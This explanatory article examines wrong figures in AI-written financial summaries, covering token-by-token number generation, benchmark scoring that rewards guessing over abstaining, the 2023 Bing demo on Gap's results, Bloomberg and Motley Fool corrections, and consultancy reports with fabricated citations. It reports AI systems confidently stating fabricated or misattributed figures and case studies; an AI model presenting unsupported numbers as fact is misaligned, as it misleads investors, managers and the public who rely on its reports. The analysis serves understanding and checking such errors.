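# Fabricated numbers in AI-generated business and financial summaries

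## How a language model comes to state a wrong figure

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Companies, banks and consultancies use them to summarise earnings reports, answer questions about spreadsheets and draft board papers, and some of the resulting figures are wrong. These errors are a form of *hallucination*, researchers' term for model output that its source or the facts do not support.

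A business summary usually has to match a source, such as a filing, table, workbook or ledger. In *FAITH*, a test of models on company accounts, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict or misrepresent the material the model was given, from extrinsic ones, in which the model answers from memory and gets a fact about the world wrong. They consider the intrinsic kind more relevant to finance, because the figures that matter there are recent, often confidential, and supplied with the request.

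### Writing a number one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word may be a single token, while a rare word or a long number takes several. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, and adds it to the text. The model produces figures the same way it produces words. After "Revenue rose to $" it might produce "4", then "80", then "million", each because it was a likely continuation of the text so far. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, describes this as predicting plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts.

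If the request includes the source, the source is part of "everything before it". That is how a model can copy a figure correctly: training has made the number printed beside "Revenue" a very likely thing to write after the word "revenue". But no step in the procedure looks up the cell, and no step compares the finished figure with it. (A model that runs code is a partial exception, since a program does the lookup or the division.)

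A likely number also looks like a true one, because the model learned what is likely from real figures. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) traces the problem to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text whose statements are not labeled true or false. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so mistakes in them disappear as models grow. A model can also learn that a birthday consists of a day and a month, but it can't work out a particular pet's birthday this way because the date follows no pattern.

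The research paper behind that account makes the argument mathematical. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, start from an easier task than writing: sorting statements into valid ones and errors, where half the examples are true and half are plausible falsehoods drawn at random. Any language model can do this sorting, by accepting the statements to which it gives a probability above some threshold. They prove that the two tasks are linked:

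rate of errors in writing ≳ 2 × rate of errors in sorting

The full bound subtracts two corrections. One is the ratio of valid statements to possible errors, which is small for a birthday (one right date against 364 wrong ones). The other measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this too is small after pretraining. Under a related bound, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

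A small company's 2017 operating profit that appears once, in a single filing, is much like one of those birthdays. But the bound on birthdays concerns recall, so it doesn't estimate how often a model will misreport a figure in its input.

There is some evidence that wrong figures also tend to contain common digits. In real-world data, numbers beginning with 1 are much more common than numbers beginning with 9, a pattern called Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found the same skew in a large training corpus and in the digits that models generate, and found that it was stronger in the first digit a model got wrong. Removing a small set of digit-selective units corrected some of the errors, so the bias seems to be one cause among several.

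### Three kinds of wrong figure

Take an invented company, Northfield Tools, with this income statement:

| $ million | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 480 | 400 |
| Cost of goods sold | 312 | 252 |
| Gross profit | 168 | 148 |
| Operating expenses | 108 | 96 |
| Operating profit | 60 | 52 |

Suppose a model, asked to summarize a company's 2025 results in one sentence, writes, "Revenue grew 16.7% to $480 million, operating profit came to $52 million, and management expects revenue of $530 million next year." The $480 million is right, but the other three figures are wrong in different ways.

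The $530 million is a *fabricated figure*, a number that neither appears in the source nor can be calculated from it. The statement contains no forecast. A reader can detect the fabrication by searching the source for "530" and checking whether the number could be calculated from other figures there.

The 16.7% is a *miscalculated figure*, meaning the inputs are right but the arithmetic or the formula is wrong. Revenue rose by 80, from 400 to 480, and the model divided the increase by the new revenue instead of the old. The correct growth rate is 20%. Searching the statement for the figure does not help, because neither 16.7% nor 20% appears in it and a search would flag both. A person or program has to redo the calculation.

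The $52 million is a *misattributed figure*, a number that the model copied correctly but labeled with the wrong company, item, period, unit or scope. It is Northfield's operating profit from the 2024 column, but the sentence is about 2025. Comparing those labels reveals the error. Searching the source for the number does not, because the number is there, and there is no calculation to redo. Writing "$480 thousand" for revenue would be the same kind of error, with the wrong unit instead of the wrong year.

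A figure can count as miscalculated even when the arithmetic is correct. If the summary gave Northfield's gross margin as 12.5%, it would have correctly divided 60 by 480, but that formula gives the operating margin. The gross margin is 168 divided by 480, or 35%. Checking only the arithmetic would not catch this error.

Accountants already check documents this way in a *tie-out*, where a reviewer traces each figure back to its source. A figure is *grounded* if a reader can trace it to a stated place in the source, or calculate it from figures that can be traced. By that definition, the $52 million is grounded but still wrong, so a reviewer who checks only that the number appears in the source will miss the error. *Reconciliation*, by contrast, means checking that two records of the same money, such as a ledger and a bank statement, agree. It matters most when a model is keeping the books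 rather than describing them.

### Copying, calculating and deciding what a figure means

A model needs several skills to write the Northfield sentence. The simplest is copying, which Zhang and colleagues call direct lookup. The model has to reproduce one cell of the table, and it typically goes wrong by taking the neighbouring column or row, or by omitting a scale that the table states only once, such as "$ million" in its corner.

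They divide calculations into three grades, which the same table can illustrate. Revenue growth compares one item across two years. Gross margin combines two items from one year. The change in operating margin, from 13.0% to 12.5%, takes four figures and three operations, and a mistake at any step makes the result wrong. In their tests, errors became more common as the calculations got longer.

A model can also get a calculation wrong when the prompt contains every input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the right answer is 1. The model receives the word as tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, and not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues conclude that letting a model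 search for more documents may do nothing to fix this type of error, where no information is missing.

It is harder to check whether a figure has been interpreted correctly, because the number itself may be accurate. If someone asks for Northfield's "profit", the answer could be 168 or 60. If a note to the accounts says that the $60 million of operating profit includes a one-off gain of $15 million from the sale of a warehouse, a summary stating that Northfield "earned $60 million from selling tools" is wrong about what the figure covers, even though it copies the right cell from the right year. The table doesn't show this, so a checker has to read the note and know why it matters.

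Public companies' filings contain many such notes. The *10-K* is the annual report that US listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the country's financial markets regulator. It also records much of what its figures mean in *XBRL*, a machine-readable format that labels each figure with its item, company, period and unit. A program can catch Northfield's $52 million by comparing the periods in these labels, but the labels don't capture everything about what a figure means. *NumTrace* (2026), a test of models that search SEC filings and report numbers from them, includes claims that can be computed from a filing but still violate the accounting rules that define the number.

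### Why models guess instead of abstaining

None of this explains why a model writes $530 million when it could write "the statement gives no forecast". Models can *abstain*, which means saying that the source does not support an answer instead of giving one. The main explanation for why they often don't is how developers score them.

Developers compare models on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual rule gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this rule abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance.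 The tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit.

To discourage guessing, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes penalizing wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A model should answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure should therefore abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer. Setting *t* to zero removes the penalty, as on an ordinary exam.

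The proof concerns the best strategy for a test. That real models guess *because* of such tests is a further claim, and the evidence for it is less direct. OpenAI published a comparison of two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini scores two points higher than the other model when only right answers count, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers, which shows how badly such scoring can mislead. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the difference in wrong answers, since the two models differ in many ways. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer with an experiment that rewarded models during training for saying "I don't know" when uncertain. A moderate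 reward cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Some of the evidence comes from mathematics problems, and it is an open question whether the effect carries over to summaries of accounts.

Human ratings probably add to the pressure from scoring. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during later training often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one, and the model learns to give the confident one.

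For financial summaries, *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (Li and Liu, 2026) distinguishes numerical competence from numerical discipline. Competence is the ability to calculate correctly when the task calls for it, and discipline is the tendency to state no amounts when the input contains none. A model could be highly competent but have little discipline. Northfield's forecast is a failure of discipline only.

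### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of the same name that Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, uses to measure guessing. Models get short factual questions from fields such as business, law and health. They have no documents or tools and are told to answer only if confident. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" counts as incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

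The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect responses divided by the total number of incorrect, partial and unattempted ones. It is best read as a guess rate, meaning how often the model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a fully correct one.

Leading models differ widely on the current version of the test, which *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* (Artificial Analysis) lists at 3,000 questions. In November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A few weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's older GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at their maximum reasoning effort, so more thinking time had not eliminated the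 problem.

These percentages are shares of the questions each model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon answered about 48% of the questions correctly, so its 4% applies to the remaining 52%, and it was wrong on roughly 2 questions in every 100. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) implies that it got more right, about 65 in every 100, and about 17 wrong.

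AA-Omniscience tests recall without a source, so its percentages also don't measure errors in summaries. A summariser has the source in its input and can go wrong by reading the wrong column, which the test can't detect. A model with a rate of 59% might copy an income statement correctly, while one with a rate of 4% might still take operating profit from the wrong year. The rate is most relevant when a user requests a figure that the source doesn't contain, because the model again has to choose between guessing and abstaining. Even then the rate is only a hint, because the model can misuse other numbers in the document, which a question without a source doesn't supply.

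## Bing's summary of Gap's quarterly results, 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft showed reporters a summary with much the same faults as the Northfield sentence. The company was introducing a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that could run searches and summarize the results. Yusuf Mehdi, a marketing executive, went to the clothing retailer Gap's investor pages and asked Bing for the "key takeaways" from Gap's release on the third quarter of 2022, then for a table comparing Gap with the sportswear retailer Lululemon. "Think how much time that would've taken otherwise," Mehdi told the audience, according to *Microsoft's Bing AI made several factual errors in last week's launch demo*, a CNBC story that the South Western Times republished.

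Six days later Dmitri Brereton, an independent search researcher, published *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023), a post listing errors in the demonstration. He told CNBC that he found them by accident while writing a comparison of Microsoft's and Google's new chatbots. The post, which the AI Incident Database has archived, quotes Bing's sentences about Gap, so readers can compare them with the original.

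### Bing's figures and the companies' figures

Companies often report a result twice, once under standard accounting rules and once "adjusted" to leave out items that management considers unusual. Gap's adjusted results for that quarter left out an $83 million gain from selling a UK distribution center and $53 million of impairment charges (write-downs) on the Yeezy Gap clothing line. Bing presented the margin and earnings figures it gave for Gap as adjusted. The true values below come from Gap Inc.'s release (2022) and Lululemon's release (2022).

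| | Bing | Company's release | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gap** | | | |
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (unadjusted: 37.4%) | Misattributed |
| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (unadjusted: 4.6%) | Miscalculated or fabricated |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 (unadjusted: $0.77) | Fabricated |
| Sales outlook | Full-year growth in the low double digits | Fourth-quarter sales could fall by mid-single digits | Fabricated |
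| Operating margin outlook | About 7% | None | Fabricated, or from 2021 |
| Earnings per share outlook | $1.60 to $1.75 | None | Fabricated, or from 2021 |
| Cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million | Unclear |
| Inventory | $1.9 billion | $3.04 billion | Unclear |
| **Lululemon** | | | |
| Gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% | Fabricated |
| Operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% | Fabricated |
| Earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 | Fabricated, or from 2021 |

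Bing correctly reported that Gap's net sales rose 2% to $4.04 billion and that its comparable sales rose 1%. It also gave the correct cash and inventory figures for Lululemon. Brereton's remark that Bing managed to "make all the numbers wrong" is therefore an exaggeration, though most of the figures in the quoted sentences were wrong.

The people who checked Bing also made a few mistakes. Bing's summary gave the fall in Gap's merchandise margin as 370 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Brereton marked this as an error and gave 480 as the adjusted figure, but in Gap's release 480 is the unadjusted decline and 370 is the adjusted one. Bing was therefore right, at least if the word "adjusted" in its summary applies to the whole sentence. CNBC gave Lululemon's adjusted earnings per share as $1.62, which is the figure for the same quarter of 2021. A news report quoted on Slashdot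 described Gap's 3.9% operating margin as including the impairment charge, but that margin excludes both the charge and the gain.

All three slips are misattributed figures. None of the three writers invented a number, whereas Bing seems to have invented several.

### Where the wrong figures may have come from

Bing's error with the 37.4% figure is the simplest to explain. Gap's release gives 37.4% and 38.7% in one sentence, along with the reason they differ, and Bing attached the second number's description to the first.

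The 5.9% operating margin can be calculated from Gap's release, although Brereton called it completely made up because it doesn't appear there. Gap's unadjusted operating income was $186 million. Subtracting the $83 million gain and adding back the $53 million charge gives $156 million, or 3.9% of sales, which is the adjusted margin Gap reported. Adding back the charge without subtracting the gain gives $239 million, or 5.9% of sales.

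Bing described its figure as "adjusted for impairment charges and restructuring costs". Gap's adjustments include no restructuring costs, but the mention of impairment charges fits the $239 million. Bing may therefore have miscalculated the figure by making only half of the correct adjustment. The match may also be a coincidence, since the dozens of numbers in the release can be combined in a great many ways, and Bing did not show its calculation.

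The same exercise does not explain the $0.42. Bing said this figure was also adjusted for "tax impacts", and Gap did have an unusual tax benefit that quarter, worth about $0.33 of its adjusted earnings per share and $0.31 of its unadjusted earnings per share. Removing the benefit leaves $0.38 adjusted or $0.46 unadjusted. There is no obvious way to derive $0.42, so the figure seems to be fabricated.

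The most serious error is in the outlook, where the summary replaced a possible fall in sales with growth. According to Bing's summary, Gap was "reaffirming" its full-year guidance, but CNBC reported that Gap had withdrawn that guidance in August. The November release forecasts sales for the fourth quarter only, a limit Brereton's correction omits, and doesn't forecast operating margin or earnings per share.

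Two of Bing's three forecasts match ones Gap made in 2021, but in different releases. Gap Inc.'s first-quarter release (2021), published in May, forecast adjusted earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 per share for that year, the same range Bing gave, but an operating margin of about 6%. Gap Inc.'s second-quarter release (2021), published in August, forecast a margin of about 7%, Bing's figure, but by then the company had raised its earnings forecast well above $1.75. Neither release forecast sales growth "in the low double digits", as Bing did. Gap expected growth of more than 20% in May and about 30% in August.

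Bing's figures for Lululemon follow a similar pattern. Its earnings per share figure for late 2022 is the same as Lululemon's adjusted figure for the second quarter of 2021, which was $1.65 according to the company's release on Business Wire. Bing's gross margin of 58.7% and operating margin of 20.7% are also closer to that quarter's 58.1% and adjusted 20.6% than to the correct values, though neither matches.

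The model may have mixed in figures from 2021, either from its training text or from other pages that Bing's search had found. That would explain the exact matches, but this is a guess, because both companies have published many quarters of results and some past figure will often be close to a wrong one. Whether the $1.60 to $1.75 range counts as fabricated also depends on which source it is judged against. It is fabricated relative to the November 2022 release that Mehdi asked about, but if the model took it from the May 2021 release, it is a misattributed figure from the wrong year. A reviewer who has only the 2022 release can establish that the range is unsupported, which is enough to delete it, but can't tell where it came from.

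### Why the figures looked right

Bing's summary opened with the correct sales figures, in wording that Brereton thought Bing had copied from Gap's release. The wrong figures followed in the same style, with margins given to one decimal place, earnings per share to two, and the earnings forecast as a range, as such forecasts usually are. The summary also included real details from the release, such as the Yeezy Gap charge and the effect of discounting, which made the numbers beside them seem to come from the release too.

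Most of the errors were also small. An operating margin of 5.9% instead of 3.9% or 4.6% is unremarkable for a clothing retailer, as is a gross margin of 58.7% for a company that had reported 57.2% a year earlier. Bing's figures correctly showed that Lululemon had higher margins and earnings per share, while Gap had more cash and inventory, so someone who knew roughly how the two businesses compared would have seen nothing wrong.

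Bing's table misstated the sizes of the differences between the two companies. It listed similar inventories, $1.9 billion for Gap and $1.7 billion for Lululemon, when Gap's was about 75% larger. It also showed Gap with about four times as much cash as Lululemon, when Gap had about twice as much.

An attentive reader could have questioned the sales outlook without opening the release. According to the summary, sales grew 2% in the latest quarter, and a company growing at that rate seldom expects growth above 10% for the year. But noticing the mismatch required comparing the summary's first sentence with its last.

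### Six days and a reply

Mehdi told the audience that the searches had been recorded the day before, as OnMSFT reported in *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report*, so Microsoft had time to check the figures before anyone else saw them. Neither the people who prepared the recording nor the reporters who watched it seem to have raised the errors publicly before Brereton's post. By Microsoft's count, more than a million people signed up to try the product in the first 48 hours. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) called the demonstration "really compelling" before discussing Brereton's findings.

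That same week, viewers quickly spotted a mistake in Google's demonstration of a rival chatbot, Bard. Gordon (2023) reported in Fortune that this error had wiped billions of dollars off the company's market value. Bing's demonstration contained many more errors, but to find them, viewers had to open two earnings releases and compare the numbers one by one.

Microsoft told CNBC that it had analyzed the findings and expected the system to make mistakes during the preview period. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post on the first week of testing, the company said it planned to send the model four times as much grounding data for questions that call for direct factual answers, "such as numbers from financial reports". Grounding data is text from the pages that Bing's search has found.

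That plan makes sense if the model had received only part of Gap's release and filled in the rest. It might well have helped with the cash figure, which comes further down the page, but probably not with the gross margin. The model had almost certainly received the passage about the margin, because Bing's sentence uses Gap's own phrases, but it still attached the wrong description to the number.

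The demonstration is good evidence of what these errors look like and how easily an audience accepts them, but a single case can't reliably show how often they occur. The model behind it is also nearly four years old. Controlled tests on company filings are a much better guide to the agents of 2026, which are language models that work through several steps and use tools such as search and code.

### Corrections at news publishers

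Some financial publishers have since made AI-written summaries a regular product. Roush (2025) reports in *AI-generated articles appearing on Quartz* that by January 2025 the business site Quartz had been running AI-generated summaries of earnings reports for months under an "experimental" label. Bloomberg News began putting AI-generated bullet points at the top of its articles the same month.

Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of these summaries by the end of March, according to a New York Times story excerpted in Price (2025), *NY Times: "Bloomberg Has a Rocky Start With A.I. Summaries"*. One article correctly reported that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day, but the summary above it gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 removed summaries with a Google search. One had wrongly described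 the United Steelworkers union as opposing a mill owner's plans.

These examples involve dates and positions, not amounts of money, so they are weak evidence of how often Bloomberg's tool gets a financial figure wrong. They do show that a correct source directly below the summary doesn't prevent errors.

Bloomberg defended itself by saying that 99% of the summaries met its editorial standards. If the other 1% were the three dozen it corrected, it would have published about 3,600 summaries in that time. Outsiders can't check the percentage without the real total, and a count of corrections includes only the errors that somebody noticed. Bloomberg also said its journalists had "full control" over whether a summary appeared, but staff told the media newsletter Status that they couldn't stop the tool from publishing errors (Darcy, 2025, *Bloomberg and the Bots*).

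A clearer case of a wrong financial figure came in August 2025. Roadzen, an insurance technology company, reported quarterly revenue of $10.9 million, about 4% below the $11.4 million that analysts had expected. The investment site Motley Fool published an article about the results under the byline "JesterAI", its name for a system that combines several language models with its own software. The article put analysts' estimate at $21.26 million and reported a 48.7% miss, as a syndicated copy, *Roadzen Posts 22% Q1 Revenue Gain* (2025), still shows.

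The article correctly calculated that $10.9 million is 48.7% less than $21.26 million, but the $21.26 million estimate was wrong. Comparing the article with Roadzen's accounts would not have shown whether the estimate was right, since analysts' forecasts come from elsewhere. However, the article gave Roadzen's revenue growth as 22%, which implies revenue of about $8.9 million a year earlier. For the estimate to be right, analysts would have had to expect revenue to more than double. It isn't known whether a language model invented the $21.26 million or the system picked it up from faulty data, so the error in this AI-written summary is confirmed but may not be a hallucination.

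Roadzen's shares fell 10.2% on the day the article appeared, Quartz reported in *This insurance company's stock tumbled after an AI-generated article reported inaccurate data*. They were up 11.5% on the following Monday afternoon, after the company publicly disputed the figure. The timing suggests the article did some damage, but the results were also new and slightly disappointing, so it's hard to say how much of the fall the wrong estimate caused.

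Motley Fool corrected the article the day after publishing it. In an editor's note, the site said that an earlier version had "used incorrect analyst estimates" and that the numbers had changed. By then, other sites had republished the original. Nasdaq.com took its copy down, but AOL's was still online when Quartz wrote about the case the following Monday.

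## Consultancy reports and board papers: what the public record shows

Anyone can check a summary of Gap's results against Gap's release. Consultants' reports are harder to check because they cite dozens of sources, and board papers draw on records that outsiders never see. The best-documented cases involve Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the "Big Four" accounting firms, which also run large consulting businesses. Outside investigators have found faults that they attribute to AI in reports from all four. Most of the proven faults are in citations, quotations and case studies, and only a handful of figures are in question.

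### Deloitte's reports for two governments

The evidence is strongest for Deloitte, because the firm acknowledged using AI on both reports. The first, a 237-page study published in July 2025, was meant to help the Australian government enforce its welfare rules. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, says a researcher found that the study cited nonexistent academic papers and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte then issued a revised version disclosing that it had used Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models. The firm refunded part of its fee of about US$290,000 but wrote that the changes did not affect the findings or recommendations.

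The second report, a 526-page document published in May 2025, advised the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador on its shortage of nurses and doctors. The province paid nearly C$1.6 million for it. On November 22 the Independent, a local news outlet, reported that Deloitte had cited made-up papers and had credited real researchers with work they hadn't done. One of them, the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy, told the outlet that the paper credited to her "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors.

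Deloitte Canada told Fortune that it stood behind its recommendations and was correcting a small number of citations. It said that AI had not written the report, but that staff had used AI "selectively" to support some citations. Three days after the Independent's story, no refund had been announced.

Nobody has shown that a figure in either report is wrong. The Canadian report gives more reason for doubt, because Deloitte used some of the made-up papers in cost-effectiveness analyses, which weigh what a measure costs against the good it does. Such analyses usually borrow numbers from earlier studies. If one of those numbers came from a paper that doesn't exist, correcting the citation won't make the number reliable. If the papers only backed up numbers from elsewhere, Deloitte may be right that its findings are unaffected. Its statement doesn't make clear which was the case.

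### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG's *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, published in October 2025, is about how businesses use AI to serve customers. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, later examined the report. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* judged that only five of the 45 citations accurately pointed to real sources. Another 28 resembled a real source but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to identify. GPTZero's notes also record a wrong year for two of the five and a wrong author for another.

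A garbled title matters less if the source supports the claim. Of the 33 citations that the investigators could match to a likely source, they found that 12 sources supported KPMG's claims, seven partly supported them and 14 did not. In a case study about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" in the cited source were people, not software. This resembles a misattributed figure, because the word appears in the source but means something else there. KPMG also seems to have cited a Japanese railway company's 2019 press release as evidence of its AI agents, although the release doesn't mention AI.

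GPTZero has a commercial interest in such findings, and its article ends by inviting readers to try the product. Fortune (2026), in a story about GPTZero's work on research papers, notes that critics have often faulted AI detectors for flagging text that people wrote. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, replied that checking whether a cited paper exists is a different problem because the answer can be verified. That is fair, although GPTZero acknowledges that its citation checker produces more false alarms than misses.

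The case against KPMG doesn't depend on the software. The Financial Times verified the findings, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. Transport for London, Swiss Federal Railways, the Swiss bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service told the newspaper that KPMG had misdescribed their use of AI. By June 13, 2026, KPMG had withdrawn the report and was investigating, Constantin (2026) reported in *KPMG pulled its AI report*. It is therefore well established that several of the case studies were wrong. The claim that a language model wrote them is an inference, though a reasonable one given how consistently the citations were garbled.

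### PwC Middle East and EY

GPTZero's next investigation, also titled *Chasing the Hallucinations*, covered four reports that PwC Middle East published between 2024 and 2026. The OECD, which tracks AI incidents, dates the case to July 29, 2026, in *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026). More press coverage followed in August.

One of the four reports, *Transforming Governance*, promotes a PwC method called Citizen Pulse for collecting and analyzing public feedback. It lists Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia as users. GPTZero found no support for that claim in the cited pages and little sign that the method exists outside the report, although PwC's Australian firm seems to have run surveys under the same name between 2018 and 2023. Another of the reports cites a paper on air quality in Riyadh that does not appear in the named journal.

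The evidence that AI caused these faults varies in quality. GPTZero's detector gave an 84% chance that AI had written all of *Transforming Governance*, but this is weak evidence given the criticism of such tools. Another report has a link with a tag identifying ChatGPT as its origin. This is better evidence, but it shows only that somebody used ChatGPT to find the linked page, not that ChatGPT wrote the text around the link.

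According to eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports*, PwC Middle East said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations" and that it had quality control processes, but it didn't explain how the errors came to be published. New citations can fix a bad reference for a true claim, but they can't support the claim that four governments use Citizen Pulse unless a source for it exists.

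There is less public evidence about EY. GPTZero also investigated a 44-page EY report on fraud in customer loyalty schemes, published in December 2025. Stokel-Walker's *AI hallucinations appear to be creeping into consulting reports* describes problems with the EY report's list of sources. A critic quoted by Raconteur complained of "contradictory statistics" as well as fabricated citations, which suggests some of EY's numbers were wrong too. GPTZero has since published a similar investigation of Accenture.

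### The figures in question

The GPTZero investigations of KPMG and PwC single out five specific figures:

| Report | Figure | What GPTZero found | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG | User numbers for Doctolib, a medical booking service | They seem to date from 2022; Doctolib now claims 90 million users and 500,000 healthcare professionals | Probably misattributed (wrong period) |
| KPMG | 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority | KPMG's own survey has 71% for 2025 and 64% for 2024 | Unclear, possibly none |
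| PwC | 13 million charging points for electric cars in China | The cited source has 3.58 million public ones | Unclear, possibly misattributed (wrong scope) |
| PwC | A statistic about 60% of US electric vehicle owners | Neither cited source contains it | Unsupported |
| PwC | A figure of 73%, apparently from PwC's survey of chief executives | The cited article doesn't contain it | Unsupported, possibly correct |

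None of the five is a proven fabrication. KPMG credited the 55% to "KPMG research". GPTZero treats it as the same statistic as the 71% and calls the gap suspicious, but allows that there may be an innocent explanation. One possible explanation is that the 55% is for chief executives who rank AI as "their top" priority, while the 71% is for those who consider it "a top" priority. Fewer people will rank something first than near the top, so both figures could be right.

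The 13 million figure fits a count of charging points better than a count of cars. China's National Energy Administration counted about 12.8 million charging points at the end of 2024, including private ones. If PwC meant all charging points, its figure was about right but its citation was wrong. If it meant only public ones, it used a real number with the wrong scope. GPTZero thinks the writer confused chargers with cars, because International Energy Agency data include a figure of 13 million for electric car sales in China. But that figure is from the agency's 2026 data, and PwC cited the 2025 edition.

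The investigators checked whether the cited sources contained the 60% and 73% figures, but didn't establish whether the figures were true. They found the figures unsupported, which is a weaker finding than that they were invented. A reviewer doing a tie-out would still reject both because a reader can't trace them.

The other numbers in these reports may still be wrong. GPTZero chooses reports to investigate by running an automated search for bad citations, and its staff then look more closely at selected claims. They did not try to verify everything in the KPMG report. A program can quickly find that a cited article doesn't exist in a journal, but checking a percentage means opening the source, finding the number and reading what it describes. Investigations like this would therefore turn up more false citations than false figures even if the two were equally common.

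A doubtful figure can also spread before anyone questions it. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report, and some of the coverage included the 55% figure. Tian uses the term "secondary hallucinations" for cases like this, where people and AI systems repeat an error because a respected firm published it.

### Two stories about internal figures

The Big Four reports are public and were written largely for marketing or advice. Two widely shared stories are more relevant to wrong business figures because they describe numbers given to a company's own managers, but the evidence for them is much weaker.

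AlgeriaTech, a technology news site, tells the story of a team that gave Claude access to several data sources and had it prepare quarterly board presentations. Some of the numbers were wrong, but they were close enough to the true ones that nobody questioned them for months. Eventually someone compared the presentations with the source data and found discrepancies across several quarters. AlgeriaTech describes the story as an anecdote and credits it to Nate B. Jones, an AI commentator and former head of product at Amazon Prime Video. The account is therefore at least secondhand, and the article doesn't explain how Jones learned of the events. It also names no company and gives no dates or figures.

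AlgeriaTech adds, without giving evidence, that Claude invented numbers when it couldn't find the data it needed. That is possible, but a number close to the true one could also be last quarter's figure, like Northfield's $52 million, or the result of a wrong formula. To find out which explanation is right, an investigator would need the presentations, the data and a record of what the model had received.

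The other story comes from an anonymous Reddit post about a company whose AI tool had supplied invented analytics for about three months. Outsiders can't confirm that the company exists or which figures were wrong. On another forum, one reader dismissed the story as just a Reddit post, while others believed it because they had seen similar things at work. One of them described correcting two invented figures during a presentation to a large group, and said nobody suggested checking the rest. These replies are also anonymous, so they don't corroborate the original post.

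Both stories are believable, but they are similar enough that one could be a retelling of the other with the details changed, so counting them as two independent incidents would be a mistake.

AlgeriaTech's article also cites a February 2026 test of six AI presentation tools, which comes closer to a measurement. The testers gave every tool the same prompt and checked each factual claim in the results. The best tool got 44% of its claims right and the worst got none right. Statistics were the least reliable type of claim. But the article doesn't name the testers, and one prompt is a tiny sample. The tools also seem to have worked from a topic rather than a company's own data, which makes the test a poor guide to board papers.

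### The $67.4 billion estimate

Many articles on this subject claim that AI hallucinations cost businesses $67.4 billion in 2024. The figure's earliest dated appearance seems to be in *The Hidden Cost Crisis*, an article that the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack published on May 24, 2025. Spivack credits the "AI Hallucination Report 2025" from the website AllAboutAI and gives no method. The article doesn't define a loss, list the companies that suffered one or state a margin of error. It first describes the money as losses "attributed to" hallucinations and later as "documented losses", but doesn't cite any documents.

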